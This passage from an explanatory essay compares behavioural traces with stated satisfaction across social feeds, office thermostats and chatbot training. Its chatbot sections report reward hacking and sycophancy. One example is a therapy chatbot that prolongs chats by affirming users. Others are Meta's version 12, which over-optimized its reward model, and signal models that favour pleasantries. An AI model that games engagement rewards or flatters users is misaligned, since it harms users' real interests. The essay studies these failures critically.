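A session therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1 + q + q² + … = 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each of them brings a net value of v − W. The user can leave then only if the last item failed to tempt the impulsive self. The unwanted part therefore lasts p + p² + p³ + … = p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs the user W. Writing T for expected session length and U for the expected value of the session to the deliberate self,

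T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

U = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T is a behavioral trace, and U is the model's version of underlying value. Temptation adds to T and subtracts from U. If U would be negative, the person stays away, and both T and U are zero.

Take two feeds, one of tutorials and one of short clips, and let W be 1.

| | Tutorials | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| Value of a wanted item (v) | 3 | 3 |
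| Chance of wanting another (q) | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Chance that an item tempts (p) | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Wanted items per session | 5 | 4 |
| Unwanted items per session | 0.25 | 4 |
| Session length (T) | 5.25 | 8 |
| Value to the user (U) | 9.75 | 4 |

The clips get about 50 percent more use but give the user less than half the value. A platform that tested both feeds and kept the one with longer sessions would keep the clips. If it then made the clips even more tempting, sessions would lengthen until p reached about 0.89, where the user would watch 12 items per session and gain nothing overall. Any further increase would make the deliberate self stop opening the feed, and use would fall from its highest level to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues connect this with people who quit a platform "cold turkey" after being among its heaviest users.

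Users with better alternatives would leave earlier. With the other numbers in the table unchanged, a person opens the tutorial feed if W is below about 2.9, but opens the clips only if W is below 1.5. The platform could detect the lost users by counting visitors, but the average session among those who remain would still be 8 items.

The two measures can disagree even without temptation. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever the most engaging feed isn't the most valuable one, it either is more tempting or holds the user's interest longer with less valuable items. If nothing tempts the impulsive self, a drawn-out course with v = 1.5 and q = 0.9 gets 10 items of use and yields a value of 5, while a concise one with v = 3 and q = 0.8 gets 5 items and yields a value of 10. A chatbot that spread one answer over ten messages would get more use in the same way.

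Temptation isn't always harmful, either. If the more tempting items in the clips feed are also better, so that v rises from 3 to 4 as p goes from 0 to 1, the user does best when half the items are tempting. Sessions are still longest when the user gains nothing, which now happens at a p of about 0.92.

Engagement is a safe target when no content is very tempting and all of it is about equally valuable. Kleinberg and colleagues put a limit on the user's loss in that case. If p never exceeds 0.05, every feed's v is within 0.1 of 3, and the best feed has sessions of 5 items, then maximizing engagement reduces the user's value by at most about 1.2 units out of roughly 10. Session lengths alone are not enough to tell whether a platform's content meets these conditions, because a rise in either p or q makes sessions longer.

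Surveys help, but a platform can misread them too. Suppose it asks clips users after each session how worthwhile the visit was, and they answer accurately. By the formulas of Kleinberg and colleagues, average value would rise with session length up to 16 items and then fall. It would rise at first because people in longer sessions tend to have wanted more that day, which is no reason to keep anyone longer. But an analyst who looked mostly at ordinary sessions would conclude that longer ones make people happier, and might lengthen them by making the clips more tempting. It would be more useful to ask people how much time they meant to spend. In the example, tutorial users would report wanting 5 items and getting 5.25, while clips users would report wanting 4 and getting 8.

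Offering more choice doesn't solve the problem either. In an extended version of the model, the user sees previews of several items, and any one of them may draw in the impulsive self. If each preview has a 20 percent chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is 67 percent. Autoplay also raises p, by removing the moment when the deliberate self could have stepped in.

Some of these results depend on stronger assumptions than others. The finding that session length can't distinguish interest from temptation requires little more than that both exist. Kleinberg and colleagues also tried a version in which the deliberate self tires gradually instead of stopping all at once, and the user behaved in much the same way. The sudden exit requires a person who correctly foresees how visits will go. Someone who keeps expecting to watch only one clip would keep opening the feed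 after its value had turned negative. The model also treats items as random draws from a fixed pool, whereas real feeds adapt to each user, and it leaves out habits that build up over months.

The most important assumption is that only the deliberate self's view counts. In the table, the unwanted clips are worth nothing. If each were worth a little over 1.5, about half as much as a wanted one, the two feeds would tie, and at any higher value the feed with more of them would be better. No amount of session data could establish that value. Kleinberg and colleagues show that a well-meaning platform can make this mistake, but they don't estimate p or q for any real platform or show how often the mistake occurs.

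Users may also try to correct the algorithm themselves. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models users whose deliberate self decides whether to accept a recommendation and whose impulsive self decides how long to stay with it. For example, a person may want calm music at work but find it hard to turn off a favorite singer. If she listens to the singer for ten songs and calm music for four, an algorithm that maximizes listening time will keep recommending the singer unless she refuses more than 60 percent of the time. Each refusal means giving up some enjoyment now, so refusing is worthwhile only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali finds that steering becomes much easier when users can send a signal that takes even a little effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest. The paper applies the same reasoning to a therapy chatbot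 that prolongs conversations by affirming whatever the user says. Once users steer in this way, a skipped song is partly a deliberate message to the algorithm, unlike the worn floor tiles that researchers valued because people wore them down without meaning to.

### What changes the report

Economists have traditionally dismissed what people say because little depends on the answer. Beshears and colleagues agree that people shouldn't take self-reports at face value, but they think it would be strange to infer a person's interests without considering the person's own view. They also found that investors who had picked low-fee index funds were more confident in their choice than those who had picked expensive ones. Asking people how sure they are may therefore show where their choices are least reliable, even if we don't fully trust their answers.

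Expectations shift S even when V stays the same. According to expectation confirmation theory, which Richard Oliver developed in two papers in 1977 and 1980, satisfaction depends on what people expected and how the experience compared. If two people would both score an office 7 out of 10, the one who expected a 5 will be more satisfied than the one who expected a 9. But the theory also holds that high expectations can make the office seem better, so a promise can either raise or lower satisfaction. Staff who move from a basement may love a building that disappoints colleagues who had seen the architect's renderings. Similarly, an answer that amazed users of an early chatbot may annoy people who have since used a better one. A falling satisfaction score is therefore weak evidence that a product has got worse.

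Social desirability moves S toward respectable answers. *Nudging to donate organs* cites research in which most shoppers said they would stop buying a brand if its maker used child labor, but far fewer did. Some were surely flattering themselves. Others may have meant it and then bought their usual brand out of habit, in which case the distortion was in B. Office workers' reluctance to admit that they stayed home because of a bad building looks more like a distortion in S. Similarly, a user might tell an interviewer that he mostly asks his chatbot about work even if he doesn't.

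Any report people give after an experience depends on how they remember it. *Prolonging Medical Procedures to Exploit the Peak‐End Rule* describes an experiment in which people held a hand in painfully cold water at 14°C for 60 seconds. In another trial, they did the same but kept the hand in for 30 more seconds while the water warmed to 15°C, which was still painful for most. The longer trial involved more pain overall, but people remembered it as less unpleasant because its ending was milder. This is the best-known support for the peak-end rule, which holds that people judge a past experience mainly by its most intense moment and its last one.

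Alaybek, Dalal and colleagues (2022), in *All's well that ends (and peaks) well?*, combined 174 results and found a strong correlation (0.58) between peak-and-end ratings and later judgments of the whole, but the average of all the moments predicted those judgments about as well. Strijbosch, Mitas and colleagues (2019), in *From Experience to Memory*, suspected that the peak-end rule works best for simple experiences such as pain. They showed 40 students a virtual-reality film of about 14 minutes with both pleasant and violent scenes, and averages predicted the students' memories better than peaks and endings did. Elapsed time also seems to matter. *End-of-visit experience and patient trust in traditional Chinese medicine outpatient care* cites research in which the rule stopped predicting people's judgments between three and seven weeks after the event.

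In the results that Alaybek and colleagues combined, the duration of an experience had essentially no effect on how good people remembered it being. Session length measures only duration, so it could be almost unrelated to satisfaction ratings given from memory, even when users rate honestly and temptation doesn't prolong their sessions.

The end of a conversation seems to matter in chatbot ratings. In *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022), paid workers rated each reply and then the whole conversation, and their ratings of later replies tended to predict the overall score better than their ratings of earlier ones. *Understanding User Satisfaction with Task-oriented Dialogue Systems* (2022) reports that a good suggestion counted for more in the last turn than earlier. Users often find out in the last turn whether the system has done the job, so giving that turn more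 weight needn't be an error of memory. Such an error is easier to suspect when an office worker rates a whole year in the week after the heating failed.

The wording and timing of a question also affect stated satisfaction. Back (2025) reports that the influence of peaks and endings on people's judgments of their well-being depended on whether the question was global or more specific. People use the same scale differently too, so one person's 3 may be another's 4. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (2026) introduces an automated judge that predicts how a particular user would rate a chatbot's reply. The judge performs best when it draws on that user's history and adjusts its scores to how that user applies the scale.

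*Pre-occupancy evaluation* (Dávalos Quevedo, Luna Navarro and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of surveying the same group of 60 employees in Dortmund, Germany. In March 2023, the researchers emailed everyone a 15-minute questionnaire. About ten weeks later, they placed codes on the desks and at the office entrances, which anyone could scan over three weeks to rate the room they were in. Personal control over conditions scored lowest in the emailed survey, while acoustic privacy scored lowest in the on-the-spot ratings. A renovation team with only one of these results might have spent its money differently. However, acoustic privacy also scored poorly in the emailed survey, at 1.7 on a five-point scale. The season and format differed as well as the timing, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of asking on the spot.

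The same office shows how non-response can distort S. Fifty-six of the 60 employees answered the emailed survey, which left little room for non-response bias. The codes brought in 168 responses, but participation declined over the three weeks, over a third of the responces came on Mondays, and two rooms supplied the most feedback. Employees could answer as often as they liked, so a few frequent respondents could have skewed the totals. Dávalos Quevedo and colleagues found no significant difference in average satisfaction between days of the week, so the surplus of Monday answers probably distorted the results little. The problem is harder for chatbot companies that rely on a thumbs-up button, because they don't know what the silent users thought.

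Sometimes people have no opinion until somebody asks for one. *Preferences as fairness judgments* questions whether people have stable rankings that a survey can measure, partly because constructing a complete and consistent ranking takes enormous mental effort. An employee who has never thought about "acoustic privacy" will still rate it, and a paid rater who must choose between two chatbot poems may invent a preference on the spot. S then depends heavily on what the question brought to mind. *Experimentally Revealed Stochastic Preferences for Multicomponent Choice Options* notes that choices also vary with context, framing and the number of options, and that people may construct preferences when they choose. If so, the person may have had no settled preference for either B or S to measure.

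### When the product changes what people want

All of these causes leave V unchanged, but a building or product can also change the person who uses it. Office workers who spend years in air conditioning may come to want cooler rooms than they once would have accepted. B and S can then both be accurate and still differ from measurements taken a few months earlier.

The best evidence about AI comes from Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They directly adjusted a language model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to talk with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. After each conversation, participants rated how engaging and likeable the AI was from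 0 to 100.

In the first session, participants found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, as the relationship-seeking versions lost some of their appeal and the relationship-avoiding ones gained some. Helpfulness ratings barely differed between them at any stage. Attachment to the relationship-seeking versions grew even as their appeal fell. Participants reported about 6 points more sadness on average when conversations with these versions ended, and that sadness grew over the month, while their sense that the AI understood them declined. Four weeks of use brought no discernible benefit to their psychological or social health.

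Kirk and colleagues interpret this as a separation between liking and wanting, a pattern known from addiction research. The evidence for wanting is a little weaker than the evidence for liking, because sadness rose mostly in the final week and may partly reflect participants' coming loss of access. The fall in engagement is based on more than 37,000 ratings over the month. A developer who trained a model on first-session ratings would have overestimated how engaging people would find the warm versions four weeks later. Training on the desire to come back might have led to the same versions, even though that desire had less and less to do with enjoying them.

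## Building controls that learn from occupants' behavior

Unlike most building researchers, engineers who automate heating and lighting have continuous records of what people did, matched with what the same people said. Their studies are small and cover only simple acts, such as turning on a heater or a light. But some of these engineers have gone beyond post-occupancy evaluation by training software on the records and letting it run the building.

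### Heated chairs in a California office

The standards for office temperatures rely on two models. Predicted Mean Vote uses air and radiant temperature, humidity, air speed, clothing and physical activity to estimate how warm an average person would feel. The adaptive model derives an acceptable indoor temperature from the temperature outside. Both describe large populations, and people differ too much for either to predict well how one office worker feels. In *Personal comfort models*, Kim, Zhou and colleagues (2018) set out to predict individuals' preferences instead.

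Other researchers had built personal models by surveying the same people repeatedly, but respondents tire and stop answering. Kim and colleagues wanted feedback that people would provide without extra effort. They gave 38 workers in a northern California office chairs with built-in heating strips and fans, and let them adjust the chairs as they liked. Every 20 seconds, each chair logged how hard it was heating or cooling, whether anyone was sitting in it, and the air temperature and humidity. Three times a day, an online survey asked the workers whether they wanted to be warmer, cooler or neither.

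The researchers matched each survey answer with the chair's log, the weather and the state of the ventilation system at the time. This produced 4,743 records with 67 features, such as how often the person had used the chair's heating or cooling in the past hour, day or week. For each person, they trained six machine-learning algorithms on half of their records and tested them on the other half, repeating this for 150 random splits. They left out four people who had never asked for a change, because a model can't learn from only one kind of answer.

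They scored the models by a measure called AUC. For the answer "cooler," it is

AUC = chance that the model gives a higher "cooler" score to a moment when the person wanted to be cooler than to a moment when they didn't

Kim and colleagues averaged this over the three possible answers. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. The median score was 0.73 with the best algorithm for each person, compared with 0.51 for the two standard models. Individual scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.96, so some people's answers were barely predictable.

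Chair use predicted the answers better than any other group of features. On its own it scored 0.69 on average, while time and date, indoor conditions, weather and ventilation data each scored between 0.60 and 0.63. Adding all the other features to chair use raised the score by only 0.04.

The comparison with the standard models slightly favors the new ones. Kim and colleagues chose each person's best algorithm after seeing the test results, and the median across all six algorithms was 0.68. The random splits could also put two records from the same afternoon in different halves, which makes prediction easier than it would be for the following month. In addition, AUC is 0.50 for any model that always gives the same answer, even if that answer is usually right. The adaptive model scored exactly 0.50 for 30 of the 34 people, as would a model that always predicted "no change." Such a model would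 usually have been right, because about 70 percent of the survey answers were "no change," but it would have been useless for control because it could never detect when somebody wanted a different temperature.

Kim and colleagues had turned to behavior to get away from surveys, but they still used survey answers as the ground truth, the answers a model must reproduce to count as correct. Chair logs alone couldn't have shown whether chair use was related to comfort. The models needed about 64 answers per person before their accuracy leveled off, which takes more than four working weeks at three answers a day. They suggest that chair use could eventually replace surveys as the ground truth, but a score of 0.69 seems too low for that, and they could only calculate it because they had the surveys.

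### Why people turned on the heat

In *Advancing comfort technology and analytics to personalize thermal experience*, a dissertation based on the same field study, Kim (2018) looked at what people were doing when their behavior and their answers didn't match. The chairs were heating or cooling 76 percent of the time that people sat in them, but some of this use was a default, because the software could restore a person's previous setting automatically. When people switched on the heating or cooling themselves, they usually did so within six minutes of sitting down.

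The most common reason people gave for using the heater was that it felt pleasant. Relieving back pain came second, and improving thermal comfort third. Some workers ran the back heater while reporting in the survey that they wanted to be cooler. A control system that treated heater use as a request for a warmer room would have overheated the office because some people had sore backs.

An unused chair was also hard to interpret. Some workers wanted to be warmer or cooler but left the chair off because they forgot, were busy, or had a dead battery or a faulty chair. The intensity setting was more informative. People who wanted a change tended to set it higher than people who were content, presumably because the chair couldn't heat or cool them enough.

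The surveys also asked whether conditions were acceptable. In 96 percent of the answers, people called them acceptable or slightly acceptable, yet in 30 percent they asked to be warmer or cooler. Kim notes that "acceptable" may only mean the temperature isn't bad enough to complain about. This is a problem for any control system that relies on complaints.

### Corrections as feedback

Kim and colleagues predicted preferences but didn't connect their models to the building's thermostats. Some commercial products, such as the Nest thermostat, control the temperature with a schedule built from the settings people choose. Researchers have also developed reinforcement learning controllers, which try out settings and adjust to how the occupants respond.

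In *LightLearn*, Park, Dougherty and colleagues (2018) tested a lighting controller of this kind for eight weeks in five of their own offices. UT Austin's *Presentation on LightLearn at the International Building Physics Conference IBPC* describes a small computer that collects the light level, the position of the light switch and whether anyone is in the room, which it detects from the Bluetooth signal of a phone or wearable device. Occupancy matters because an untouched switch in an empty office isn't evidence of the occupant's preferences. The software learns from the occupant's behavior and chooses light levels meant to suit that person while saving energy.

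LightLearn arrived at different settings for different people. Participants reported that their lighting was slightly better overall than before. Park and colleagues also compared the controller with lights that followed a fixed schedule and lights that responded only to occupancy, and found that only LightLearn balanced comfort and energy use. June Young Park told UT Austin that a controller adapted to each room could save about 21 percent more energy without reducing comfort. The participants' reports are an especially useful check because they could have revealed discomfort even if nobody had touched a switch. But five offices is a very small sample, and people testing a controller in their own research group's offices probably understand it better than most office workers would.

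In 2020, Park and Nagy introduced HVACLearn, which applies reinforcement learning to thermostat set-points, the temperatures a heating or cooling system tries to maintain. Temperature is a harder case than light because a light switch is familiar and works instantly, whereas a room can take an hour to warm up, so the occupant may not know whether the thermostat did anything.

Most reinforcement-learning studies of heating and cooling have defined comfort by Predicted Mean Vote or a fixed temperature range, without using occupants' behavior. Elehwany, Ouf and colleagues, in *A reinforcement learning approach for thermostat setpoint preference learning* (2024), instead used the thermostat overrides that people make without being asked. Their algorithm is "off-policy," meaning it can learn from actions other than its own, in this case the occupant's. It quickly learned the preferences of every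 type of occupant they tried, with little experimentation. This is valuable because experimenting with a building's temperature makes occupants uncomfortable.

All of these occupants were simulated, however. Simulation lets researchers check what the algorithm learned against a preference they know exactly, which is impossible with real people. But programmers decide how often a simulated occupant overrides the thermostat, so the simulation can't establish how often a real person who is too hot would do nothing. Elehwany and colleagues did vary how randomly the occupants behaved, and found that this affected how much energy the controller saved.

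### When nobody touches the thermostat

A controller that learns only from corrections will treat the absence of a correction as comfort. The consequences are easiest to see with a made-up reward:

reward = energy saved − 10 × number of corrections

Suppose the controller tries a warmer summer setting that saves 3 units of energy a day but makes the occupant uncomfortable on half of all days. If she turns the temperature down whenever she is uncomfortable, the average daily reward compared with the old setting is

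3 − 10 × 0.5 = −2

and the controller will go back to the old setting. If she acts on only a fifth of her uncomfortable days, the average is

3 − 10 × 0.5 × 0.2 = +2

and the controller will keep the warmer one. She is just as uncomfortable in both cases.

Engineers can't use the log to distinguish this occupant from someone who is uncomfortable on one day in ten and always adjusts the thermostat, because both make a correction on 10 percent of days. They could raise the penalty for each correction, but choosing the right penalty would require knowing how often each person puts up with discomfort. No penalty would protect someone who never touches the thermostat. The reward would also improve if the thermostat were harder to find. A chat log is ambiguous in the same way when a user stops writing.

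Field evidence suggests that office workers often leave the thermostat alone when they are uncomfortable. Karjalainen (2007), in *The characteristics of usable room temperature control*, reports a telephone survey of 1,000 Finnish office workers. In summer, 42 percent felt uncomfortably hot in the office at least once a week, and in winter 28 percent felt uncomfortably cold that often. Yet fewer than 20 percent of those with a thermostat or adjustable heater used it weekly, and about 60 percent used it less than once a month or never.

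The survey also asked people what they mainly did when they were uncomfortable:

| Main response in the office | When too cold | When too hot |
|---|---|---|
| Put on more clothes | 58% | – |
| Open a window | – | 34% |
| Adjust the thermostat or use an extra heater | 17% | – |
| Nothing; tolerate it | – | 19% |

A controller connected only to the thermostat would have missed most of the people who were cold. Some of them may have been comfortable once they put on a sweater, so an untouched thermostat can mean that someone has solved the problem another way. The 19 percent who tolerated the heat and did nothing about it are clearer evidence that inaction does not necessarily mean comfort.

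For *User problems with individual temperature control in offices*, Karjalainen and Koistinen (2007) interviewed 27 people in 13 Finnish buildings and asked them to demonstrate their controls. People who were too hot or cold often didn't use the controls. Some hadn't noticed the thermostat or didn't know what it was for, while others misread its symbols or couldn't tell whether it was working. Most interviewees worked alone in their rooms, so politeness toward colleagues is unlikely to explain much of this.

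In shared rooms, people may also defer to one another. Kim and colleagues cite research in which preferred temperatures varied between people with a standard deviation of 2.6°C, so no single setting can suit everyone. They warn that a learning thermostat may become biased toward the few people who adjust it. In a Finnish survey, workers in one- and two-person rooms reported feeling more control over the temperature than workers in larger offices did. Deference could explain the difference, but the survey didn't ask about it directly.

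Respondents to the Finnish survey answered in November and December 2004 and had to remember the previous summer. Fewer than half of Finnish offices had cooling at the time, and turning down a radiator does little to relieve summer heat. The survey also asked for each person's main response, so we can't use it to calculate the proportion of uncomfortable moments that pass without a correction. None of the participants worked in a building with a learning controller. The evidence is strong enough to reject the assumption that inaction means comfort, but not to estimate how large a particular controller's errors would be.

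The problem is probably smaller in homes. Karjalainen's *Thermal comfort and use of thermostats in Finnish homes and offices* reports that people felt too hot or too cold less often at home than in offices and used their thermostats more. At home, 25 percent mainly adjusted the heating when they were cold, compared with 17 percent in offices. A learning thermostat should therefore get better feedback in a home than in an office, although family members can disagree about the temperature too.

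Even a deliberate correction can mislead a controller that takes the chosen number literally. Most people in the Finnish survey thought a comfortable room should be cooler in summer than in winter, which Karjalainen considers mistaken. Someone who sets the thermostat to 20°C in July probably wants a cooler room, but might be happier at 23°C. A safer controller would learn the direction of the change first and find the right temperature from later corrections.

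### Listening without waiting for a correction

One response is to measure the body, since people react physically to heat and cold even when they leave the controls alone. Ihianle and colleagues (2026), in *From Thermal Preference Prediction to Adaptive Thermal Intervention*, combine data from wearable sensors with a model of each person's comfort, and use reinforcement learning to decide when to make the surroundings warmer or cooler. Their data didn't include indoor air temperatures, thermostat settings or energy use, so they compare control strategies in a simplified environment and don't present the experiments as a test of a working heating system. A wearable could detect that someone who never touches the thermostat is getting warm, but warm skin isn't always unpleasant, as with the people who enjoyed their heated chairs, so someone still has to ask the wearer whether they're comfortable.

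Engineers can also delay giving the software control. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of automated heating and cooling, describes a system designed to be introduced in three stages. The software at first only monitors the building, then guides adjustments, and finally sends temperature settings directly to the building's controls. The monitoring stage would be a good time to survey people who never touch the thermostat, before the controller starts counting their inaction as approval.

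## How chat logs are turned into a training reward

Training a chatbot on its chat logs takes several steps, and errors can enter at any of them. Software records an event, and a rule turns the event into a label. The label can be wrong because the same event can have different causes. For example, a user who stops writing may be content or may have given up. A reward model learns to predict the label, and developers use its scores to select training examples or to run reinforcement learning. Then they test the new model on live users.

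*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the whole process in unusual detail for the models behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta started from its Llama 3.1 models and built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, the last eight after the public launch in July 2024. Its stated goal was to increase engagement.

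### From an event to a label

Suppose a parent asks a pirate character for a bedtime story at 9:00 and gets one immediately. Meta experimented with predicting five things that might happen next:

| Event | Meta's interpretation | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The user sends another message within 10 minutes | The reply was engaging and satisfactory | Trace |
| The user reacts with a "love" emoji | Strong approval | Stated; a momentary rating |
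| The user reacts with a thumbs-up | The reply was helpful or accurate | Stated; a momentary rating |
| The user reacts with a thumbs-down | The reply was poor or unhelpful | Stated; a momentary rating |
| The user writes feedback about the reply | The reply needs improvement | Stated |

Only the first of the five is a behavioral trace, though Nie and colleagues call them all "user behaviors." Its label is 1 if the parent writes back at 9:06 and 0 if the reply comes at 9:11. It is also 0 if the parent reads the story aloud and doesn't need to write again.

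For most of these events, Meta trained a separate signal model, usually a fairly small language model with 8 billion parameters. It reads the conversation and the reply and gives a predicted chance p that the event will follow. If s is the label, training reduces

loss = −[s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p)]

If the model predicts an 80 percent chance that the parent will continue, the loss is 0.22 if the parent does and 1.61 if not. Over many conversations, training on this loss moves the predicted probability toward the share of users who continue after similar replies, whatever their reasons for continuing.

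Meta's main reward came from a larger preference model rather than the signal models. This model was trained on annotators' choices between two replies, with the comparison formula that most reward models use. Nie and colleagues trusted these choices more because user signals stayed noisy even after extensive filtering. But they asked annotators which reply was more engaging, so even the stated judgments in this pipeline were about engagement. The choices were hard to predict. Guessing would match annotators 50 percent of the time, and a preference model trained on data up to mid-November 2024 agreed with them on 63 percent of the live-chat comparisons in its newest batch but only 55 percent of those in the following batch.

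### From a label to a new model

Meta then reuses the request for the bedtime story in a method called rejection sampling. It first filters the logs for privacy and safety, removes near-duplicates and limits any one character to 3 percent of the sample. One of several models then writes multiple new replies to the request, and the reward model scores them. The best reply becomes a training example if its score is above a fixed threshold. The ranking also uses predictions of whether the user will continue the chat and whether they will give a thumbs-up.

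The candidates don't have to include the reply the parent received. The parent's reaction to that reply affects the new model only indirectly, by helping to train a signal model that scores replies the parent never saw.

The chatbot's model learns to imitate the selected replies and is then trained by reinforcement learning on the preference model's score. For the reinforcement learning stage, Nie and colleagues wanted requests that the current model handled badly. Choosing requests with the lowest average scores overrepresented role-play and romantic conversations fourfold, because the preference model scored long conversations lower regardless of quality. They found it more reliable to choose requests for which several replies got very different scores.

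The training rewards one reply at a time, although Meta judges the finished model by a week of use.

### The live test

For each new version, Meta ran an A/B test, a randomized comparison in which one group of users gets the new model and another keeps the current one. Each group typically received 10 percent of the traffic for seven days. Nie and colleagues compared the groups on two measures:

breadth = average share of days on which a user engaged at all

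depth = total engagement / number of users who engaged at least once

In the second formula, engagement is an amount, such as the number of messages sent over the week. The reported gain, or lift, is the percentage by which engagement in the new model's group exceeds that in the other group.

Depth leaves out people who don't engage, so it can rise because lighter users have left, just as the average time spent on a service can. Breadth would fall in that case, so tracking both would reveal the loss.

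The largest increases were 8.8 percent in breadth, from version 14, and 19.4 percent in depth, from version 13. Nie and colleagues say seven of the eight versions after the launch improved on both measures, but their detailed results show six, and both increases were statistically significant in only four of those. Part of the gain came from new features. Letting users request pictures raised breadth by 1.7 percent, and breadth rose another 2.1 percent when the next version began sending pictures unasked, alongside other changes. Training a model on requests from the latest version's users, rather than on requests from earlier versions, increased depth by 10.6 percent.

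Nie and colleagues didn't measure satisfaction separately from engagement. They report no user survey, and they used emoji reactions to train models, not to judge the results. They did track other aspects of quality, such as the share of replies that broke a character's instructions, which fell from 26.6 percent in version 2 to 5.8 percent in version 8, according to an AI judge. That drop probably pleased the people who wrote the instructions. But a 19 percent rise in depth could mean that users enjoyed the conversations more or that they found them harder to leave, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model of temptation. Seven days is also too short to detect the kind of fading appeal that Kirk and colleagues found over four weeks.

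### The failure of version 12

Before each live test, Meta calculated a win rate, the share of requests for which the reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old version's. It did this for requests from ordinary users and from internal testers.

| Version | Win rate, user requests | Win rate, internal requests | Breadth lift | Depth lift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | +4.5% | +18.2% |
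| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | +0.05% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Version 12 had the highest win rate of any version on user requests, but it was the only version after the launch that reduced depth. Nie and colleagues attribute this to over-optimization, in which training had pushed the model toward kinds of replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. The low win rate on internal requests was a sign of this.

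They responded by setting a limit of 65 percent on the win rate, with 60 percent as the ideal, and by treating a large gap between the two win rates as a warning. They write that later versions stayed within the limit, but version 14 reached 68.1 percent and had the largest gain in breadth. Version 11 had also exceeded the limit and done well. The gap is a better indicator of the failure, since it was 27 points for version 12 and no more than 11 for any other version after the launch. Still, one failure is too little evidence to set a threshold for either number.

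Some problems of this kind would remain even with a better reward model. In another experiment, Nie and colleagues removed emojis from replies before the reward model scored them, so it couldn't favor replies that used emojis. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning, because the chatbot imitated the style of earlier messages in the conversation.

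### Four biases in users' reactions

The user signals looked promising at first. In a small study, predictions of whether users would continue the chat or give a thumbs-up gave win rates similar to the preference model's, and they also rose from version 7 to version 12. But after version 12 failed, Meta kept these signals out of direct reinforcement learning, and Nie and colleagues describe four biases that made them unsuitable.

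Users tend to withhold a thumbs-up until they get a concrete answer. If a character asks how old the child is and then tells a well-chosen story, the user gives the thumbs-up to the story, not the question. A model trained on that signal learns to give long answers rather than ask useful questions.

Users also tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where compliments and good-night wishes are common, so the signal model associates approval with pleasantries. Nie and colleagues link this association to the sycophancy that OpenAI had found in ChatGPT.

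The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation. A signal model can therefore predict reactions fairly well from the kind of conversation, without evaluating the reply.

Finally, the models gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed earlier in the conversation, so a dull reply to a cheerful user could score higher than a good reply to an annoyed one.

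These biases don't make the signal models bad at prediction, but a chatbot trained to raise the predicted approval could score higher by saying goodbye warmly than by telling a better story. Rejection sampling probably limits the damage, because it only chooses among replies that existing models write.

### When nobody presses copy

Meta's label for continuing treats silence as a negative answer. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, address the statistical problem this creates, using the copy button as their example. They assume that a user copies a reply only if the user both likes it and is inclined to act. In simplified notation,

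C = L × A

where C is 1 if the user copies the reply, L is 1 if the user likes it, and A is 1 if the user would copy a reply they liked. A copy tells us that L and A are both 1. When there is no copy, the user may have disliked the reply, or liked it without needing to copy it, or disliked it and been unlikely to copy anything anyway.

Users are also more likely to act after some kinds of reply than others. People often copy a good factual answer into a document but rarely copy a good joke. Treating every uncopied reply as a failure would therefore train a reward model to score factual answers above jokes, even if users liked both equally.

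Let p be the chance that users like a certain kind of reply and a the chance that they would act. If liking and acting are independent for a given reply, then

chance that an uncopied reply was liked = p(1 − a) / (1 − pa)

The numerator is the chance that a user likes the reply but doesn't copy it, and the denominator is the chance that the user doesn't copy it. Wang and colleagues keep the usual loss but change the label for an uncopied reply from 0 to this ratio. A copied reply is still labeled 1. They train a second model in a similar way to estimate a, and update the two models together because each is trained using the other's estimate.

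Suppose users like 600 of 1,000 factual answers and 600 of 1,000 jokes. They would copy 80 percent of the factual answers they like but only 10 percent of the jokes they like.

| | Factual answers | Jokes |
|---|---|---|
| Liked | 600 | 600 |
| Copied | 480 | 60 |
| Not copied | 520 | 940 |
| Chance that an uncopied reply was liked | 0.23 | 0.57 |
| Estimated number liked after correction | 480 + 120 = 600 | 60 + 540 = 600 |

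Without the correction, the factual answers appear eight times as popular. With it, the two kinds come out equal.

The example works because it starts from the right values of p and a. Developers can directly measure only their product from a copy log. The jokes' 6 percent copy rate could also occur if users liked 10 percent of them and copied 60 percent of those, and the same correction would then estimate 100 liked jokes, not 600. Wang and colleagues prove that their method is unbiased if the estimated chances are correct. Developers can't confirm that from the log alone, so they would need other evidence, such as answers from some of the people who didn't copy.

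Wang and colleagues found that the correction improved predictions on three public datasets, as measured by R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a model that always predicts the average. The new method scored 0.31, 0.52 and 0.79, compared with 0.12, 0.15 and 0.55 for treating missing copies as dislikes. The best of the competing methods came fairly close, at 0.28, 0.48 and 0.75. On one dataset, the new method's advantage over treating missing signals as dislikes shrank from about 0.65 to 0.10 as the share of liked replies that produced a signal rose from 10 to 90 percent.

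However, these experiments involved no real copying. The researchers used datasets of explicit ratings and simulated which liked replies would produce a signal. This let them check the estimates against known answers, but it also guaranteed that every copy meant approval. Real users sometimes copy faulty code to ask someone else what is wrong with it.

### What users write back

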